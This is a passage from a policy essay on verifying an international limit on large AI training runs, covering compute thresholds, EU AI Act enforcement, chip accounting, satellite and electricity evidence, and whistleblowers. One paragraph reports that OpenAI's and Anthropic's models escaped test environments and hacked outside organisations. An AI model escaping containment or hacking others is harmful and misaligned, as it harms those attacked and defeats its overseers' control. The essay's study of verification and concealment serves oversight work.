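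Under a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP, a site with 1,000 H100s would take 290 days to reach the limit, one with 10,000 would take 29 days, and one with 100,000 would take 3 days. Monthly inspections would be barely frequent enough for the 10,000-chip site and far too infrequent for the 100,000-chip site, which would need a meter that inspectors could read every day.

A state might also remove nuclear material a little at a time, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. Inspectors look for this by checking whether all the material is accounted for over a longer period. The equivalent in AI is a slow training run or one split into many small jobs. To catch it, a verifier would have to keep a running total of each site's computation as well as watch for large jobs.

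These deadlines apply only to sites and material that inspectors know about, and the states that came closest to building a bomb in secret mostly used undeclared plants. But a state under safeguards must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. An AI agreement could require the same notice for large data centres. Building one without declaring it would then be a violation in itself, so a satellite image of an undeclared site could justify a penalty before any training began, at least if the site was large enough to recognise.

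### The European Union's powers over AI companies

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models are a current example of enforcement after the fact. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can now demand access to leading models and fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, The Next Web reported in August. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

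The first test came almost at once, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's hacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

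On 6 December, about five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, even though both companies had reported the incidents themselves. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Commission may also lack authority over models that are still under development. Pistillo explains that the AI Act exempts models made and used only for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. He considers it an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Stanciuc reports that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. An agreement to limit training could not include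 such an exemption, because it would exclude the activity the agreement was meant to control.

The fines are small under the deterrence calculation. With a 50 percent chance of the maximum fine, a company would expect to lose 1.5 percent of its yearly sales, or about five and a half days' worth. A valuable model could easily earn more than that. Losing access to the European market would be a much stronger deterrent for a company with many customers there.

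After-the-fact enforcement is more reasonable under the AI Act than it would be under a ban on training. The Act lets companies train very large models but requires them to assess and reduce the risks, and a company can often correct a poor assessment. Companies also have strong reasons to cooperate with a regulator that controls access to their customers. In an agreement between states, no authority would have comparable power over a major country. If a government trained a secret model for its own military, there would be no sales on which to base a fine and no product to withdraw from the market.

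## Using the evidence together, with and without a count of chips

Satellite images, electricity records and equipment sales would each probably miss a well-hidden training site. The best argument for doing without chip records is that several weak methods together could still make hiding a site too risky.

### How weak signals add up

If the methods work independently, the chance that at least one of them detects a site is:

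combined chance = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3) × ...

Each p is the chance that one method detects the site. Suppose satellite images, electricity records and equipment sales each have a 50 percent chance. All three would miss the site one time in eight, so the chance that at least one detects it is 87.5 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect independent methods to reinforce each other in this way. Harack and colleagues argue that verifiers often need to combine imperfect tools so that one covers the weaknesses of another.

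The formula overstates the chance of detection when one act of concealment defeats several methods. Suppose half of all violators put their data centre inside a working aluminium smelter. The smelter provides an innocent explanation for the heat, the steady electricity use and the transformers, so each method detects only 10 percent of these sites. If each method detects 90 percent of the other sites, it still detects 50 percent of all sites, but the chance that at least one method detects a given violator is much lower than the formula gives.

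| Where the violator builds | Chance with one method | Chance with all three |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary new building | 90% | 99.9% |
| A working smelter | 10% | 27% |
| Average | 50% | 64% |

Even 64 percent is too optimistic, because a careful state would choose the smelter. (These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has tested the methods together against hidden sites.)

In this example, adding a different kind of evidence helps more than improving the same three methods. Doubling each method's chance of detecting a data centre in a smelter would raise the combined chance from 27 to 49 percent. Adding an informant with a 50 percent chance of exposing the site would instead raise it from 27 to 64 percent.

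Hiding a facility can also create new evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator who builds underwater may have to hire one of the few companies that have done this before, and its staff might talk. Building underground or inside a fake factory would probably also involve more people than building openly. Human sources may therefore be most useful for finding the facilities that satellite images are most likely to miss.

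The formula counts a site as detected if any method flags it, so false alarms add up too. If each of the three methods wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites, together they flag about 14 percent. Among 3,000 large power users, that is roughly 430 sites, which would take about 15 years to visit at 28 inspections a year. A verifier could wait until at least two methods flag a site, which would cut the false alarms to about 22 sites. But the chance of detecting a data centre in a smelter would then fall from 27 to 3 percent.

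A verifier will therefore often have suspicions that it can't confirm. Baker and colleagues suggest that it first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or organisation more closely, and then request more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off its declared computers during the investigation. That would stop a violation at a declared site but not at a hidden one.

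Combining methods also helps only if they cover the same route to a violation. Baker and colleagues argue that an operator will pick the route with the lowest chance of detection. If meters catch 99 percent of secret training at declared sites but other methods catch only 27 percent of hidden sites, the operator will build a hidden site, and the meters will not improve the chance of detecting it.

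### What a count of chips adds

With production records, a verifier could keep accounts of chips much as the IAEA does for nuclear material:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips that inspectors have found

The result limits what all hidden sites together could contain, and an operator can't lower it by disguising a building.

Koopmanschap and Barten calculate a rough global version from Epoch AI's public estimates. They describe the units as chips, but Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip can count as several units.

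| Group | Million H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese buyers, not individually traced | 1.1 | 6% |
| Other owners, not individually traced | 3.4 | 17% |
| In sites on Epoch AI's map (overlaps the other groups) | 3.0 | 15% |

The map alone would leave about 17 million H100-equivalents in unknown locations. Even with the wider coverage that Epoch AI later reached, it would not locate more than half of the total. Ownership records reduce the unknown amount to 4.5 million.

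Most of the 4.5 million probably have ordinary owners, such as the smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories listed in Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect investigators to trace all but about a million, which would limit the size of any hidden cluster. That limit is still high, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

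Epoch AI's ownership data also do not show which country the chips are in, and a government could order a company to move its chips to a secret site. The limit of a million therefore holds only if the named owners can show inspectors their chips.

The next table shows how complete the account would have to be to rule out a single illegal run, using the earlier assumptions about H100s and a world stock of 20.2 million.

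| Size of run (FLOP) | Share of world stock needed, 100 days | Share needed, two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 10^26 | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| 10^25 | 0.014% | 0.002% |
| 10^24 | 0.0014% | 0.0002% |

Public estimates are far less accurate than this. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a bookkeeping error that had inflated both the untraced group and the total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of all AI computing power. Factory records that listed every chip could be much more accurate for new production. For older chips, the account would depend on what owners declared and inspectors found.

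Comparing records can expose missing chips even when nobody knows where they went. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, although Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Trade records can show similar gaps. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Investigators can use such gaps to decide which company or border to examine, though neither of these proves smuggling.

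### Why sites alone give no upper limit

Without production records, a verifier that had found 3 million H100-equivalents could not tell whether another million or another 17 million remained.

A verifier can sometimes use a statistical method to estimate the total number of data centres from two independent searches. Suppose satellite images reveal 60 sites and electricity records reveal 50, with 40 sites on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 40, or 75 sites, of which the verifier has found 70. But if another 20 data centres were inside smelters, where both searches missed them, the estimate would still be 75. This method is therefore unsafe against a state that is trying to hide data centres, for the same reason that the formula for combined detection fails when both searches miss the same sites.

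Electricity would be a poor substitute for chips in such an account. Baker and colleagues point out that it has many other uses, so a verifier would have to examine much of the economy to account for it.

### One search or a permanent one

Production records also affect how long the search for hidden sites must last. With controlled supply, the verifier needs to search only once, as Koopmanschap and Barten argue, but if new chips can reach hidden sites, the search never ends. A simple model shows the difference:

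hidden chips next year = (hidden chips now + newly hidden chips) × (1 − share found)

Suppose a state starts with 100,000 hidden chips and inspectors find 30 percent of those still hidden each year. With no new supply, about 17,000 are left after five years. If the state hides another 100,000 each year, it has about 211,000 after five years, even though inspectors find the same share.

An extra 100,000 a year would be a small part of current production. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

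Even with controlled supply, the first search has to be thorough, because the 17,000 chips left in the example could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than six months. Some new chips may also go missing in transit, so a real agreement might need more than one search.

### Tracking chips or tracking data centres

Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips partly because an operator could split one training run among many sites. Their example is a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres of 5,000 each. They think a state could easily afford this even if splitting made the run 30 percent more expensive.

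They add that inspecting data centres would still involve checking chips, because inspectors would want to know whether a building contained AI chips and what those chips were doing.

The best evidence against relying on chip counts is the history of American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. Public allegations of smuggling cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that these cases are between 10 and 80 percent of the total smuggled, a very wide range for a verifier to work with.

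However, export controls are a weak test of what a treaty could do. They restrict sales, whereas a treaty could have inspectors follow each chip to its final site and check that it stays there. Scher and Thiergart wanted governments to supplement the existing controls by tracking resales more closely.

Chip records could also be used to estimate how badly the controls had failed. Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled computing power in two ways, from chips that left legitimate supply chains and from sales on the Chinese black market. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, which are fairly close given the evidence. Nobody has made a comparable estimate of the computing power in hidden data centres.

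The choice of verification method hardly matters for most of the world's AI chips. Five American companies owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and both their purchases and their largest buildings are easy to track. The disagreement is about the remaining chips, which are in smaller buildings and may change owners several times.

### Verification without special chips

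Some proposals need no special features inside the chips. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which states install simple monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the results confidentially. They think this could work within a few years if states made a serious effort. They also assume training will spread to small data centres, so the scheme would have to cover those too.

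Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement by itself. Only one uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached to the machines, either to record data passing between chips or to measure things like power use. The other three use whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

Most of the technical layers still need chip records to deal with hidden sites, so this doesn't show that an agreement can do without chip-level evidence. In the attached-device layers, the verifier either follows chips from the factory until their destruction or makes sure that AI servers have tamper-proof cases that block forbidden work. To be sure of either, it has to know what the factories produced. Without production records, only the three human layers would still cover hidden sites, supported by satellite images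 and inspections.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A large training project involves many people who could expose it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. A hidden site would also have builders, maintenance staff, suppliers and accountants. If each of n people independently has a chance r of revealing the project, the chance that at least one does is:

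chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − r)^n

If 300 people each have a 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 95 percent, but it falls to 3 percent if 30 carefully chosen people each have a 0.1 percent chance. Both figures assume that people decide independently whether to talk, which is doubtful here too, because a state that watches its staff closely makes all of them less likely to talk.

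Whistleblowing is difficult if an employer can read its employees' messages. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the verifier run a secure office nearby and that all relevant employees visit it regularly. If every visit is the same length, a whistleblower's visit doesn't stand out. An employee could check the employer's declarations on a computer there, with representatives of both sides in the room but unable to see the screen. The parties would agree in advance what employees may reveal, which should reduce the risk to trade secrets.

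Money and protection could encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, and awarded $600 million in 2023. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum. The verifier could discourage false accusations by paying only when other evidence confirms the report.

The programme's main weakness is that the suspected state chooses whom to send, so it could leave out everyone who works at the hidden site. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the list with publications and social media, but this would not reveal a technician who had never published anything. A state could also divide the work so that few people understood its purpose. Fewer people will need to know that purpose as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

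The verifier can interview employees and check their answers for contradictions with each other or with the operator's declarations. This does not depend on anyone's willingness to expose the project, but it works badly if the employees have rehearsed a consistent story. More reliable lie detectors would help, though Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because they could be abused.

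Intelligence agencies can look for informants, intercept communications or break into computers without the other state's permission. Of the three human sources, only they do not need official access to the hidden site's staff. But other states may find the agencies' evidence hard to check, and may suspect a rival of inventing it. Baker and colleagues think smaller countries could rely on the major powers to watch each other, which would work only as long as those powers wanted to expose each other's violations.

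Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of these three sources as unclear, but value them because states could begin using them without new technology. A good tip could make the other methods far more useful, since inspectors who know which smelter to visit do not need to search 3,000 sites.

### The two regimes compared

The table compares an agreement that has reliable production records with one that has none. Both use satellite images, electricity records, meters, inspections and human sources.

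| Test | With chip records | Without chip records |
|---|---|---|
| Does it find undeclared sites? | It shows how many chips are missing, and other methods must find them. The main search comes at the start. | It can find large sites and some hidden ones, but can't show how many remain. The search is permanent. |
| Can it tell AI training from other activity? | Delivery records show which known sites have AI chips. Meters help to separate training from inference. | Inspectors have to enter suspicious buildings to find out whether they contain AI chips. Meters still work at declared sites. |
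| Does it resist disguise? | Disguising a building does not change the number of missing chips. Smuggling, old stockpiles and false factory reports remain risks. | One good disguise can defeat several methods, which leaves informants and intelligence. |
| Does the evidence arrive before the model exists? | Often, because the operator must obtain the chips first. | Often for a large new building, but perhaps never for chips hidden in an existing one. |

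Chip records might also fail only in part. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei were the only maker whose output went unrecorded, a verifier could add a generous estimate of that output to the number of chips unaccounted for and still calculate a limit, though a looser one. If many makers went unrecorded, including some unknown to the verifier, the verifier would have no total from which to calculate a limit.
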